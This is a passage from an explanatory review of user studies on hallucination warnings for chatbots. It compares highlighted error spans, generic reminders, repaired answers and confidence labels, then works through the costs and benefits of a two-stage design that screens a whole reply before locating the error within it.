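| Followed correct advice | 66% | 71% | 52% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% |

Highlighting made people more sceptical of wrong advice, a statistically significant change. It also appeared to make them more sceptical of correct advice, but that change was not significant. The reminder improved how people responded to both wrong and correct advice, and Bo and colleagues found a significant improvement in the ratio of appropriate reliance to over-reliance. On the jar questions, neither method improved appropriate reliance, and neither significantly changed final accuracy on either task.

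People also spent significantly longer on highlighted advice than on plain advice, while the reminder added little time. They rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and it made them feel less confident. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

These results are better evidence about the two forms of warning than about the two kinds of detector. The highlights marked words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, but such a word can still be correct. The reminder was the same on every answer, so it contained no information about which advice was wrong. That makes its success a little surprising, and with so many comparisons in the study, a result with a p-value of 0.04 could be due to chance. The reminder may also lose its effect as people get used to it.

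Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, removed the problem of inaccurate highlights by using errors that people had labelled. Their 148 participants read biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average, and then judged whether a related statement was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Correct judgements | Opened the Wikipedia page | Trust belief (1 to 5) |
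|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Errors highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Correct facts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Errors removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Errors replaced with vaguer statements | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Removing the errors or making them vague led to significantly better judgements than highlighting them. The difference between highlighted errors and plain text was not significant, so the study does not show that highlighting does harm, only that even perfectly accurate highlights may fail to help. One possible reason is that people who saw the errors marked felt less need to check the source, although the difference in page visits was not significant either.

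The successful versions are a form of repair, and they depend on accurate detection. For example, deleting everything that LettuceDetect-Large marked in RAGTruth's question-answering data would remove about one supported character for every two hallucinated ones and leave 38% of the hallucinated text. Users would see a cleaner answer with no sign of the remaining errors. Do and Geyer also checked and edited the vague statements by hand, which a deployed chatbot could not do.

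Highlighting does better on users' own ratings. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), Do, Ostrand and colleagues showed 208 IBM employees an answer with correct and incorrect parts, then several ways of marking it. Colouring every phrase by its factuality score raised trust on a seven-point scale from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. It also made the answer easier to check in the first experiment, but not significantly so in the second. Colouring individual words made checking harder in the second experiment, possibly because it put more marks on the page.

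More people preferred marks on phrases (53%) than on single words (27%). A token-level detector may therefore need to join its flags into phrases before showing them, even if flags on single words are more exact. Do and colleagues did not measure whether the marks led to better decisions. They also always showed the unmarked answer first, so the order could explain part of the rise in trust. They left out marks on the whole response because users in an earlier study found these hard to interpret and unhelpful for finding errors.

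A warning can also describe the error in words. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025) gave 18 people a history quiz with a chatbot that sometimes hallucinated. One group saw no warnings, one saw the general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and one saw warnings about the specific problem in the answer.

| Quiz accuracy | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
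|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chatbot answers | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Subtle hallucinations | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Obvious hallucinations | 56% | 69% | 81% |

The specific warnings did best, and the people who saw them reported the most trust in the system. This is weak evidence because each group had only six people. The specific warning also differed from the general one in two ways, by flagging a particular answer and by saying what was wrong with it. Some participants found the warnings confusing and asked why a system that could detect the error didn't give the right answer.

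Much larger experiments suggest that whole-answer labels have small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a medicine, with various labels for confidence and sources. People who saw a high-confidence label rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, while those who saw a low-confidence label rated it at 3.62. The type of label also had small effects on trust, but these disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment with 419 people, a warning led to more dislikes but hardly changed how often people liked or shared the content.

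Users can also misunderstand a single score. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the whole response was correct, and others as the share of the response that was correct. A 34-fact biography with five errors would score about 85% under the second interpretation but 0% under the first. An utterance-level score should therefore come with a plain explanation, such as "this answer may contain an error".

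When a detector highlights suspect text, users may assume that the unmarked text has been checked, as *SpanUQ* warns. This risk is greatest when the detector relies on disagreement between repeated answers, because a model that repeats the same wrong claim every time will appear certain. Highlighting supported text can mislead too. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) highlighted the facts that an answer drew on. The highlights helped people with limited time recognize correct answers, but tended to convince them that wrong answers were right.

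These studies don't show that highlighting words leads to better decisions than a warning on the whole answer. Highlights make more sense for someone who plans to check or edit the text, such as a support agent reviewing a draft, than for a customer who wants a quick answer. A carefully corrected answer would probably help the customer more than either kind of warning, if the detector is accurate enough.

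### Screening the reply, then locating the error

A two-stage system runs an utterance-level detector on every reply and a token-level detector only on the replies that the first one flags. Huang and Lane describe response-level detection as useful for screening but too coarse for feedback on specific errors. The token-level detector can provide that feedback.

The main advantage is fewer false marks. In the shop example, the strict setting flags 140 of the 1,000 replies, 45 of them correctly, so 32% of the replies that reach the second stage are hallucinated, compared with 5% of all replies. Suppose the token-level detector marks part of the error in 80% of hallucinated replies and marks something in 30% of good ones, and that the two detectors make mistakes independently.

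| | Token-level detector on every reply | Strict screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated replies with the error marked | 40 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Good replies with a false mark | 285 of 950 | about 29 of 950 |
| Replies the token-level detector has to process | 1,000 | 140 |

Screening loses four correct marks and avoids more than 250 false ones. Avoiding false marks matters most for repair, where each one could lead the system to replace a correct name. Screening also saves computation if the token-level detector requires a lot of it. If that detector needs ten times as much computation as the screen, the two-stage system would use about a quarter as much as running the token-level detector on every reply. Screening would help less if both detectors tend to be wrong about the same replies, which seems likely when they use similar models or training data.

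The second stage would suit a detector such as TokenHD-0.6B, which locates errors well but raises many false alarms, because few clean solutions would reach it after a good screen.

A separate screen is less useful when token scores require almost no extra computation, as with probes that run during generation, because the system can combine those scores into a judgment of the whole reply. Locating errors has little value if the system discards every flagged reply. Screening first is a poor choice when a single missed error would have serious consequences and the token-level detector finds errors that the screen misses.

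Developers also need to decide what to do when the screen flags a reply but the second detector marks nothing in it. The screen may have raised a false alarm, or the reply may have a problem that can't be traced to particular words, such as an omitted warning about a refund. In the example, there would be about 75 such replies, and nine of them (12%) would be hallucinated. That is above the 9% threshold for blocking at the refund costs, so the system should still hold these replies back or pass them to a person. If a missed error cost $5, the threshold would be 29%, and the system should send them.
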